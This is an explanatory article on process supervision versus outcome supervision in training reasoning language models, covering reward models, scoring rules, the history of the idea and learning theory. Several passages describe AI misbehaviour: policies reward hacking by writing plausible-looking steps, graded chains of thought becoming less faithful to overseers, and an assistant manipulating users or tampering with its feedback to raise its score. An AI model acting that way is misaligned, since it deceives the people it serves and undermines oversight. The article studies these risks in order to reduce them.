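# Process supervision and its use in training reasoning models

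## What process supervision is

Process supervision trains an AI model with feedback on each intermediate step of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Most of the research uses language models that solve mathematics problems, because a person can check a line of working and a program can check the answer, but the distinction applies to any task with steps. The research organisation Ought (2022), an early advocate, illustrated it with a system that advises a business. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns on its past decisions, while a process-based adviser learns to imitate decisions that looked good to a human supervisor beforehand, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. Ought favoured process supervision partly for safety, since a system that optimises a measured result may find ways to game the measure. Lightman, Kosaraju and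 colleagues (2023) reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that step feedback also helped to pick out correct solutions to hard mathematics problems, and many researchers have since pursued it for that reason.

### Policies and reward models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from all the text so far. Given a mathematics question, it can write out its working before the answer. This working is called its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reasoning models, such as GPT-5 Thinking, as producing an explicit chain of thought before they answer.

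Experiments on process supervision divide a model's solution into steps, usually one per line. In one of Lightman and colleagues' problems, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The model calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, multiplies out to get 5x = 6x − 14, and finds that x = 14. It generates each line from the problem and the lines already written. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, call a model in this role the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues call it the generator.

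The policy generates words partly at random, so its solutions vary between attempts, and some are wrong. A second model, the reward model, is therefore used to score the policy's output. It is normally also a language model, with extra training to predict a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of step-scoring models into choosing among solutions and training the policy.

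The simplest way to choose a solution is best-of-N, in which the policy writes N solutions and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The policy doesn't change. Lightman and colleagues took N as high as 1,860 and graded each winning solution by its final answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that under this grading, a reward model gets no credit for correctly marking down a solution with a right answer but bad working, and its own score may fall as a result.

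Reinforcement learning changes the policy by making outputs that received a high reward more likely. Uesato and colleagues used a simple version called expert iteration. In their process-based variant, the policy proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the reward model picked the best, and the policy continued from there until it gave an answer or had written 15 steps. The researchers then trained the policy on the solutions from this search and repeated the cycle. Their most outcome-based variant had no reward model. The policy wrote 96 complete solutions, and only those whose final answer matched the answer key could be used for training. A reward computed by a fixed check like this is now called a verifiable reward.

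A reward model's mistakes matter more in training than in choosing between solutions, because the policy adapts to them. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step rewards can be hacked, because the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable if the scorer favours plausible-looking steps over valid ones.

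### A right answer from wrong reasoning

An example from Uesato and colleagues shows how the two kinds of feedback can differ. Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model has to work out how many masks he uses every 2 days. It first correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the correct answer despite the false statement. The researchers chose this as a bad case from a policy they had trained only on final answers.

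A reward model needs labelled examples to learn from, and under the paper's labelling rules this solution would yield the following.

| Line of the solution | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | correct | correct |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from the labels in the middle column, where every line has the same label as the final answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from those in the right-hand column. To produce these, human annotators found the first line with a major mistake, and the researchers labelled every line before it correct and every line from it onward incorrect.

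The label in the last row applies to the whole solution so far, not just to that line, so it may look odd next to the right number, 12. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that steps after an error inherit it, so whether each one is correct on its own has no clear answer. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by ending their labels at the first incorrect step. Under that scheme, both kinds of feedback give the same information about a fully correct solution, but process supervision gives more about a faulty one because the label also locates the error.

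Reinforcement learning on final answers would treat the face-mask solution as a success and make more writing like it. Process feedback would reward the first line and stop there. Uesato and colleagues measured the gap with what they called trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. They reported it separately because anyone with an answer key can filter out wrong answers, while errors of the face-mask kind pass straight through the filter. (In their experiments the two kinds of supervision came out close on final answers and further apart on trace error.)

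As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for the rest. Their example is computer chip layout, where a program can measure power consumption and area directly, but feedback on each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

### From step scores to one score

A PRM scores each step of a solution, so comparing whole solutions requires a rule for combining the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and computed it by multiplying the step scores together. Another common rule takes the minimum, on the view that a chain of reasoning is as good as its worst step. If a solution has four steps scored 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97, the product is about 0.36 and the minimum is 0.40, so the doubtful third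 step largely determines the result under either rule.

The minimum and the product give different scores to long solutions. Ten steps scored 0.95 each have a minimum of 0.95 but a product of about 0.60. With twenty such steps, the product falls to 0.358, slightly below the 0.361 of the four-step solution with one very weak step. This penalty for length is reasonable if each step really has a 5% risk of error, because a longer solution is then more likely to contain one, but not if the model simply tends to score sound steps at 0.95.

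The same arithmetic carries over into training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the reward for a step as the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct,

r_t = log q_t,

where q_t is the PRM's score for step t. Adding these rewards over a solution gives the logarithm of the product of the scores. No logarithm of a probability is above zero, so every extra step costs the policy something unless the PRM is certain of it, and a policy trained on this reward alone has a reason to write fewer steps.

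The choice of rule can change which solutions are selected while having little effect on the accuracy of final answers. In Lightman and colleagues' test, selecting by the product solved 78.2% of problems and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6%, though they noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, compared the product with the geometric mean, which corrects for length (ten steps at 0.95 still score 0.95). When Zheng deleted a step from one candidate solution and rescored it, the selected solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 pairings of scoring model and benchmark, by 9.6 percentage points on average. On unedited solutions to 500 competition-level problems, scored with a PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team, the product gave 372 right answers and the geometric mean 369, but the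 two rules led to different solutions on 216 of the problems.

### Three practices with one name

In the face-mask example, process supervision means someone checks whether a step is right. Researchers also use the phrase for two other practices, and findings about one of the three often don't hold for another.

In step approval, the practice described so far, a person, or a model trained to imitate that person's judgement, decides whether a step is acceptable as it stands. Ought's supervisor does this when approving a business decision before its outcome is known, and so did the people who labelled steps for Lightman and colleagues. Step approval is linked to oversight because the judge has to understand the step. Even in this sense, the term can cause confusion. The forum post *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* recounts a 7,000-word comment thread that its author needed to work out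 what Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, meant by it. The post concludes that Karnofsky's version has different ingredients from Ought's.

A success estimate is a forecast of whether the final answer will be correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer, given the problem and the steps so far. A program can estimate this without anyone understanding the step, by having a model continue from that point several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) that the literature uses "PRM" both for models that judge the current step and for models that forecast success. Zhang and colleagues use "PRM" only for the first kind and call the second a value model.

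The two standards can disagree about the same step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates how a wrong step can score high because the policy later corrects itself, and how a right step can score low because the policy later makes a mistake. In the face-mask solution, a wrong step can score high even without a later correction. "2 days in a day" is false, but a model that continues from the end of that line, with 12 already written, will almost always finish with the right answer. Uesato and colleagues' instructions to annotators mixed the two standards, defining a major mistake as a step that contains incorrect information or one that rules out the correct solution unless the model undoes it. The face-mask line meets the first criterion but not the second.

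Uesato and colleagues describe their *outcome* reward model as estimating, at each step, the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* defines a *process* reward as the same quantity. A PRM built on these estimates scores each step, but only by the chance of reaching the correct final answer from there.

This affects how to combine the scores. Multiplying them makes sense when each is a separate judgement of one step. Forecasts overlap because each already accounts for everything before it, so Zhang and colleagues argue that the last one should stand for the whole solution. In their tests, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on forecasts, while the product or minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judgements by people or another language model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*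 (2024) also found that the last score worked best for a PRM trained on forecasts, and remarked that this amounts to using the PRM like an ORM.

Chain-of-thought grading is broader and means rewarding or penalising a model's reasoning text for any property. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses "process supervision" for directly shaping the reasoning, for example by making the steps valid, shortening the text, keeping it to a certain style or removing offensive content. The paper is concerned with how this affects people or programs that read a chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. Training on outcomes alone puts no pressure on the reasoning except to help produce a correct answer. Grading the text directly might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. The effect could also go the other way, and intervening on a model's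 reasoning might in some cases make the model much better aligned, though the paper calls this "far from clear". Ought recommended process supervision in 2022 as the safer option, while the 2025 paper lists it among the threats to oversight. Both descriptions can be accurate because they refer to different practices with the same name.

Which model receives the supervision also matters. In the best-known result on process supervision, Lightman and colleagues applied it only to the reward model. They deliberately did not train the generator with reinforcement learning, so it never learned from step rewards.

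### The alignment tax

Safer methods sometimes make a system perform worse, a loss known as the alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues observed that any such tax may hinder adoption, because developers are under pressure to deploy the most capable model. They wrote that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI was more cautious, writing that the method might prove "both more performant and more aligned" than outcome supervision if the results held outside mathematics.

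Saying that process supervision has a negative alignment tax means that it improves both performance and safety. Lightman and colleagues measured the gain in performance. They argued that it also improves safety because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, but they could not test this because they had not trained a new policy. A negative tax also means that developers who care only about performance will adopt the method, but they can replace the human judge with a forecast, or drop step feedback altogether, whenever that scores better.

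Process supervision is a case of an oversight method becoming a way to improve capability, and each kind of evidence about it has limits. The early papers and posts are good evidence of what their authors intended, but the method's actual effects are a separate question. Theory can identify the conditions under which step feedback should help a learner, but leaves open whether real reward models meet them. Controlled comparisons come closest to isolating the effect of the feedback itself, but most of them count correct final answers, so they are much more informative about capability than about oversight. Only experiments that train a policy on step rewards can show how reliable those rewards remain once a model is optimising against them. For the most capable systems, the evidence comes from the laboratories' own training reports, which contain what each company chose to publish.

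Researchers need to measure the safety benefit separately, using trace error and monitorability (how well an overseer can predict a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought). The hardest question is whether step rewards would have been developed just as soon if nobody had proposed them for safety. No experiment can settle this, and the evidence consists of dates, citations and the recollections of people who had a stake in the work.

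## What its originators said it was for

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun published the fullest early case for process supervision, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, in April 2022 at Ought, which was then building Elicit, an AI assistant for researchers. They gave two reasons to supervise process. The first was about capability, since AI could take on tasks that they thought the world needed help with but for which nobody has outcome data. The second was about safety, since AI would have no outcome measure to game.

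### Ought's argument

Stuhlmüller and Byun meant more by "process" than lines of mathematical working. They wanted AI systems that people could trust for the same kind of reason that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work. The engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. A designer would break a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, an approach called factored cognition. People would then demonstrate or grade the short tasks. In Ought's August 2022 *AMA*, a public question session, the staff gave the example of asking whether a medical study was double-blind. The system would split this into smaller questions until it reached one like "Does this paragraph state there was a placebo?", which a small model can answer by pointing to the text.

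The mathematics experiments that followed tested a narrower method than the one Ought had argued for. People graded lines written by one large model, and the work was not divided among small ones.

The capability argument is that some outcomes take too long to arrive to be used for training. A company can train a model on outcomes to keep people watching videos because it learns within minutes whether they stayed, but nobody can train a model this way on the consequences of a policy over 30 years. Ought counted long-range forecasting, government policy and AI alignment research among the areas where outcomes arrive too slowly, and worried that AI would become good at persuasion well before it could help people reason about such questions.

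The safety argument is that any measurable outcome is a stand-in for what people want and can't fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. A sufficiently capable system trained on such a measure will eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that is an easier way to get a high score. If people instead approve each part of the system because they understand what it does, its score no longer depends on the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun called this "safety by construction". They expected their two reasons to become one once AI made most of the important decisions. People who only knew how to train on outcomes would then have to either keep AI away from those decisions or hand them to systems pursuing flawed objectives.

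Stuhlmüller and Byun did not expect safety alone to persuade researchers. Training a whole system end to end on one metric nearly always improves that metric, and computer vision and language processing had both moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones. They also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure and more taste for training on outcomes. They hoped that impressive results from process feedback would change researchers' habits. In the question session, Ought said it wanted others to adopt its approach "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe".

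Ought wanted laboratories to adopt process supervision for its performance, so their later adoption of it for that reason was consistent with the plan. The plan would fail if they kept the performance but dropped the requirement that people understand the steps.

Stuhlmüller and Byun said they offered "almost no new ideas" and gave most of the credit for any new ones to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind. Uesato commented on their draft and was a lead author of DeepMind's paper later that year. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, also drew heavily on conversations with Christiano, and *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* says Karnofsky got the idea of process-based supervision mainly from Christiano. The safety argument evidently circulated in conversation before Ought published it, so publication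 dates are a poor guide to who was thinking about it and when.

### Replies to Ought

The most damaging objection, about incentives, came from Ivan Vendrov in a comment on the post. Stuhlmüller and Byun had described how a process-based system might stay process-based. One part of the system would propose changing some weights because results would improve, and another part would reject the change because the affected component would no longer have a clear role. Vendrov asked why the people maintaining the system would include such a rule when they would face strong pressure to optimise for the outcome. Another reader answered that maintainers have their own reason to be cautious, because a system optimised only for outcomes may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

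Vendrov thought modular systems could still win on cost. The maker of a robotic arm could combine general vision and action networks whose training costs were spread across many products. This would keep the parts separate, but it would give nobody a reason to supervise how each part reasons. Ought had already partly conceded the main objection by describing the pull towards process-based systems as much narrower than the pull towards outcome-based ones.

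Vendrov also doubted that process-based systems would stay understandable as they grew. A program with thousands of lines of human-written code can be harder to predict than a learned system whose objective and training environment are known. If so, people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome. The mathematics experiments can't settle this, because ten lines of algebra are far simpler than such a program.

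*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, from July 2023, is about what happens between the steps. It describes a hypothetical AI working on cheaper lidar (laser sensors) for cars. The AI thinks privately, prints a proposal, carries it out and thinks again, while people audit a random sample of the printouts. Dangerous planning could take place in the private thinking, which the auditors don't see. The post therefore argues that the phrase "process-based" confuses a plan to grade the printouts with a hope that the printouts describe everything that matters.

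The post accepts that Karnofsky's version would help with one problem, because training would never reward the AI for real-world power-seeking that happened to succeed. It also predicts a very high alignment tax for much more capable systems. In a long project, a good next step may depend on everything learned so far, and an auditor might have to redo the project up to that point to judge the step fairly. The tax "might be zero or negative" for the systems of 2023. OpenAI's result on school mathematics is compatible with that prediction, so it's weak evidence about the tax for the systems Ought was worried about.

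Readers also asked whether Ought was speeding up AI. One pointed out that others could easily copy the product. Ought accepted that Elicit might make a "non-zero contribution to ML capabilities", but expected this to matter less than improving thinking about catastrophic risks and shifting machine learning towards systems that are easier to align. It argued that if Elicit were useful enough to accelerate AI research, it would be very useful for safety research too. Ought added that it was not yet supporting safety researchers in particular well.

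The reply that it would be equally useful to both is reasonable for a product, whose makers can choose whom to help, but less convincing for a training method, because Ought had no control over who used the method or which parts they kept.

### Verifiers built for higher scores

Researchers who only wanted better results had already begun to score reasoning before it was finished. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, the set of 8,500 grade-school problems that DeepMind later used. The OpenAI team first trained models to imitate written solutions. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that a model trained this way would need about 10¹⁶ parameters, some 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. They concluded that the field needed methods that improve faster with scale.

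"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" proposed a verifier, an early outcome reward model. The team trained it on 100 sampled solutions to each problem, then used it to choose the best of 100 new samples (best-of-N selection). On the full dataset, this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that judged only the finished solution with one that made a prediction after every token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but ended up performing better. They suspected that predicting throughout a solution encouraged it to judge the reasoning, whereas the solution-level verifier could more easily memorise answers. The labels still came only from final answers, so this was not process supervision, but the result gave a performance reason for scoring partial solutions six months before Ought's post. They noted in an appendix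 that the running scores also let people see how the verifier reached its judgement. They knew that flawed reasoning sometimes produces a right answer, and treated those cases as false positives in the training data.

Li, Lin and colleagues at Microsoft and Peking University labeled individual solution steps in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (June 2022). They presented their method as a continuation of research on chain-of-thought prompting and on majority voting, in which a system samples many solutions and takes the most common answer. They labeled the steps with a program instead of paying people to judge them. The program compared each step of a failed solution with the steps of successful solutions to the same problem. If it found no equivalent, it marked that step and everything after it as wrong. For example, if the successful solutions reach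 18 through the intermediate results 7 and 9, a failed solution that calculates 8 is marked wrong from that step onward. For problems without numbers, they used a language model to check whether two steps meant the same thing.

In one example from Li and colleagues, Mark pays $5,400 for packs of cards and sells the contents for $6,500. A faulty solution gives his profit as $6,500, and the verifier's score drops from 63.7% to 40.5% at the line where the solution fails to subtract the cost. Li and colleagues noted that such scores can show a reader where the reasoning goes wrong, but they presented this as a benefit secondary to better performance.

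Their paper is good evidence that researchers could arrive at step feedback without a safety motive. However, their version did not require humans to understand the steps, whereas Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues, who both discussed alignment, paid people to read them.

### DeepMind's mixed aims

Uesato and colleagues combined the two lines of work in November 2022. They used GSM8K and the verifier from Cobbe and colleagues, tested Li and colleagues' automatic labels as an alternative to human labels, and cited Ought's post for the distinction between process and outcomes. To their knowledge, theirs was the first empirical paper to discuss that distinction.

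The originators said their main aim was human understanding. In education, an answer without a clear explanation may confuse a student more than it helps. In the longer term, understandable reasoning might help people notice when an AI uses deception or manipulation to get attractive results. They also argued that process feedback reduces a system's incentive to tamper with the way people evaluate it. They described these further motives as "yet to be empirically validated" and acknowledged that their dataset was too limited for studying certain safety problems. They pointed out that mathematics is a particularly mild test because bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction.

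The team's choice of what to measure is better evidence of its motives than its paper's introduction. To estimate trace error, the team had people check the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten models. Two people checked each of the 2,000 solutions, and the team kept only 1,560 for training its process reward model. The researchers said they reported trace error separately for safety reasons. A team interested only in final answers would have had little reason to run these checks. The researchers also wanted good scores, and they reported new best results for both final answers and reasoning in their abstract.

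### OpenAI's paper and Lightman's talk

Lightman and colleagues began their May 2023 paper with reliability. They argued that one logical error can derail a long solution, so a model that detects errors well should help improve reasoning. Three of the ten authors, including Cobbe, had worked on the 2021 verifiers. The paper mentions alignment briefly in the introduction and returns to it in a short part of the discussion. There they suggested that the negative alignment tax could lead more developers to adopt the method. They also claimed that process supervision is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning and, citing Ought, that it is "inherently safer". They released their labels hoping to prompt more alignment research.

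Their measurements matched the aim of improving performance. They scored reward models by the final answers of the solutions the models selected, and did not report trace error or test whether people found the selected reasoning easier to follow. The labelling instructions gave a step a positive label if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and made progress towards the solution. These criteria could have come from a wish to oversee a model's reasoning or to build a better problem solver.

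OpenAI also gave different purposes for the same work in its paper and its announcement. According to the paper's introduction, detecting and reducing hallucinations (invented facts and, here, logical mistakes) is essential for improving reasoning capabilities. In the announcement, OpenAI called reducing them a critical step towards building aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI). Even so, the announcement opens with the new record in mathematics before introducing the "important alignment benefit".

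Hunter Lightman emphasised mathematics even more in a talk that OpenAI posted on its forum in July 2023. Lightman listed the core questions of the MathGen team, to which Lightman belonged, including whether language models could ever solve unsolved problems. Lightman explained that models learn from human writing, and that the internet has plenty of lists of things to do in San Francisco but few solutions to hard mathematics problems. The team wanted to strengthen what models had learned from those few solutions. Lightman then gave the reasons for trying process supervision: GPT-4 had become better at mathematics, writing out steps helped, and human feedback was a powerful way to shape a model's behaviour, so it seemed natural to try human feedback on each step. Lightman did not list safety among these reasons, and brought up alignment near the end, as the "final thing" worth investigating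 about the project, before describing plans for future work.

Lightman may have chosen this order partly for the audience, since several people had joined the forum specifically for its mathematics group, and might well have started with alignment at a safety workshop. The description of the team's core questions is harder to explain by the audience, and it suggests that the team existed to improve reasoning, even if its members also hoped to improve safety.

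During the discussion, a listener who wanted language models to write proofs asked whether the method would extend to that task. Lightman said that it suited proofs because people can check each step without an answer key, although finding qualified people would be expensive. His answer shows how closely the aims could overlap, because Ought made the same argument about capability, using long-term policy as its example.

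None of these documents explains why OpenAI paid for the work. The team collected more than a million step labels, and Lightman said it had recruited mathematics and physics PhD students for a job similar to a teaching assistantship, at slightly higher pay. Researchers can hope that a project will help alignment while the people who approve its budget want a better product, or the reverse. The paper's acknowledgements thank Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, for encouraging the team to scale up data collection, but don't give his reasons.

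## Theory of what step feedback should change

Researchers who wanted models to be better at mathematics expected step feedback to speed up learning by showing where a solution went wrong. Those who wanted safer AI expected it to remove a reason for a model to manipulate whoever measures the result. Both arguments have some mathematical support, but they rely on different kinds of step reward.

### Credit assignment

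When a 16-line solution ends in a wrong answer and only the answer is labeled, the learner has to work out which line was at fault. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, note that it is especially hard in long tasks, where many combinations of actions could have led to the same outcome.

Reinforcement learning on final answers distinguishes sound steps from errors by averaging over many attempts. The simplest version makes every line of a successful solution slightly more likely and every line of a failed one slightly less likely, including the lines that were sound. Over many attempts, sound lines appear more often in successful solutions, so the increases offset these mistaken decreases. Outcome feedback therefore contains information about individual steps, but the learner may need very many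 solutions to extract it.

Two quantities make this precise. The value of a partial solution is its chance of leading to the right answer, which a success estimate tries to forecast. The advantage of a step is the change it makes to that chance:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where s is the problem and the steps so far, a is the next step, V(s) is the value before the step and Q(s, a) is the value just after it. If 6 of 8 sampled continuations succeed from the point before a step and 2 of 8 succeed from the point after it, the estimated advantage is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Eight samples give only a rough estimate. The standard error here is about 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to −0.9.

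Both quantities also depend on which policy continues the solution. A clever first step has a low value if that policy rarely completes the solution correctly.

### Advantages as rewards

If a solution starts from a value of 0.75 and has values of 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 after its four lines, the advantages of those lines are 0, −0.5, 0 and −0.25. They add up to −0.75, which is the final result (0) minus the starting value (0.75), because the values in between cancel. The policy can't change the starting value, so it gets the most total advantage by reaching the right answer as often as possible.

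Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a general version of this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. The advantages of any policy, not just the one being trained, can serve as process rewards, and a policy that maximises them also maximises the expected outcome. If the advantages are estimated, the loss in final performance is at most 2H√(Cε), plus any shortfall in the optimisation. H is the number of steps, ε is the average squared error of the estimates, and C is large if the estimates come from data that under-represent steps a policy might take. This gives some theoretical support to methods such as process advantage verifiers, which reward a policy for estimated progress.

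Rewarding the values themselves can go wrong. For example, a type of problem might have two possible methods. A rough method gives the right answer 80% of the time. A general method always works if carried out correctly, but the policy that supplies the value estimates usually gets the last step wrong and succeeds only 30% of the time. That policy picks each method half the time, so its starting value is 0.55.

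| Method | Value after choosing it | Value after the best last step | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| General | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.45 |

A policy trained to maximise the sum of values would choose the rough method, while one trained on advantages would learn the general method. Jia and colleagues constructed a problem in which the policy that maximises summed values falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum score. They therefore call the common practice of rewarding language models with estimated values theoretically incorrect. Their objection doesn't apply to choosing between finished solutions by the last value alone, because that doesn't involve summing values.

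### How much outcome feedback loses

The main theorem in the same paper is that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. It applies to a fixed set of solutions that an earlier policy generated. Process supervision gives the learner a reward for each step, while outcome supervision gives it only the sum of those rewards.

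Jia and colleagues show how to fill in the missing rewards. They use half of the solutions to find the step-reward function whose totals best match the observed totals. They then use this function to assign a reward to each step in the other half, and pass the result to any algorithm that needs step rewards. Leaving out a constant, the error in the estimated performance of a policy is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / N),

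where N is the number of solutions, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

The fitted function might score one step 0.3 too high and a later one 0.3 too low, and the total would still be correct. A new policy that took only the overrated step would then seem better than it is. The proof rules out large errors of this kind when many solutions pass through the same intermediate state. Different beginnings then combine with different endings, so an error that varied between beginnings would make some of the totals wrong.

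C measures coverage, as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step from a given state and how often the old policy did. If the new policy takes some step in 40% of its solutions and the old one took it in 4%, C is at least 10. Earlier analyses needed the same kind of ratio for whole solutions, and that ratio can be much larger. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the 20 steps in a solution, it is about a million times as likely to write the whole solution.

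For language models, this improvement largely disappears. The state is all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never reach the same state again, and the ratio for the last step equals the ratio for the whole solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a method for training language models on preferences. Standard guarantees for process supervision depend on the same ratio, so the two kinds of feedback remain equivalent in theory, but the equivalence may require more solutions than anyone could collect.

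The phrase "up to polynomial factors" also allows a large difference in the amount of data needed. To keep the error in the formula fixed, N has to grow with the cube of H, and 20 cubed is 8,000. This is an upper bound on the extra data, and the real amount may be far lower, but even a factor of ten would matter to someone paying for labels. The paper suggests that any gap in practice probably comes from "algorithmic limitations rather than inherent statistical difficulties". That may be right, but the theorem is too loose to establish it.

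A more basic limitation is that the theorem defines the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards. If only the final answer counts, the true reward is zero on every line except the last, and the two datasets contain the same information. If a person also marks down false lines, as in the face-mask solution, the marks no longer add up to the final-answer label. Switching from checking answers to asking people about steps therefore changes the objective, but the theorem only compares two ways of reporting the same objective.

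The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset, while reasoning models usually write new solutions as they train. Chen and colleagues studied this second case. They found that if one fixed dataset could cover whatever any policy might do, outcome feedback needs only about H times as many attempts as a known guarantee for step rewards. The method for fixed data can fail here because a learner that fits a reward model before exploring may get stuck where it collects no useful data, and in the worst case it never recovers. Their algorithm avoids this by adjusting its estimates of rewards and values together.

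They also found a class of two-step problems in which outcome feedback is exponentially worse than step feedback. With d features describing the rewards, a learner that sees step rewards needs a number of attempts roughly proportional to d², while one that sees only totals needs a number exponential in d. The positive results therefore depend on their coverage conditions. It remains unclear whether mathematical reasoning in language models is more like these problems or the ones where outcome feedback is not much worse.

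### A claimed separation

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) compares how many n-step solutions a learner needs to produce a verifier that recognises correct ones. According to the thesis, outcome supervision, which labels only the final answer, needs on the order of n/ln n times as many examples as process supervision, which labels every step, or about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

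The stated condition, "chain non-redundancy", is that at least two models in the class give the same distribution of answers but reason differently. Language models very probably meet it, since models trained differently can reach the same answers through different reasoning.

Even if the result were correct, it would not contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues. Guo notes that a factor of n/ln n is smaller than n, so it falls within the polynomial factors the theorem allows, and that Jia and colleagues studied learning a policy rather than a verifier.

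The proof is less convincing than the condition and does not establish the n/ln n separation. For T examples, it gives an upper bound of d·n·ln(T/n)/T on the error under process supervision and a lower bound of d·n·ln(T)/T on the error under outcome supervision, where d measures the complexity of the model class. Both bounds contain a factor of n and differ only inside the logarithm. With 20 steps and 100,000 examples, the outcome bound is about 1.35 times the process bound, far below the 6.7 that n/ln n gives. The fuller proof in the appendix derives only that the ratio of outcome error to process error is at least of order 1/log T, which would allow outcome supervision to do better. It then states a gap of T/log T, which depends on the number of examples instead of steps. The argument also assumes that final answers cannot distinguish models that differ at one hidden step, although the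 learner can read the whole solution under both kinds of supervision.

Guo also reports that on MATH, a set of competition problems, outcome supervision needed 4.8 times as many examples as process supervision to reduce a verifier's error to 15%. The formula predicts a ratio of 5.4 for the average solution length of 14.3 steps, or 4.1 after allowing for labeling errors. This is some evidence that step labels save data when training a verifier, but one ratio at one average length can't show how the saving grows with solution length.

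Theory gives a cleaner result for worked examples, which Uesato and colleagues also count as process-based supervision. *CoT Information* (2025) formalizes the problem as one where a learner sees the correct working during training but is tested only on the final answer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that longer working need not require more worked examples. The proof covers classes of rules that choose between two possible next tokens and have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. The result doesn't carry over to step rewards, because a worked example shows the right continuation at every token, while a mark on the model's own attempt shows only whether a step was good.

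### Why a judgement made at the time discourages tampering

An AI system tampers when it interferes with the process that produces its feedback. Uesato and colleagues (2022) describe an assistant that serves the same users repeatedly. If developers train it to maximise total satisfaction, it may steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If developers instead train it on people's evaluations of each action, it may still influence users, but their later satisfaction adds nothing to the reward for the action that influenced them, so training does not tend to reinforce that influence.

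Suppose an honest reply gets a rating of 0.7, while a manipulative one gets 0.4 but raises each of the next ten ratings by 0.1. The manipulative reply scores higher, 1.4 to 0.7, if the score includes its effect on later ratings, but lower if the score includes only the reply's own rating.

The formal argument comes from two DeepMind papers that predate the mathematics experiments. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) dropped the standard reinforcement learning assumption that feedback is secure and modeled an agent that may corrupt feedback before receiving it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) then showed that approving actions one at a time leaves a loophole, because an action that takes effect before its score arrives can change that score. For example, if working deserves a score of 1 and pressing a button deserves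 0 but adds 10 to the displayed score, the agent sees 10 for pressing the button and only 1 for working.

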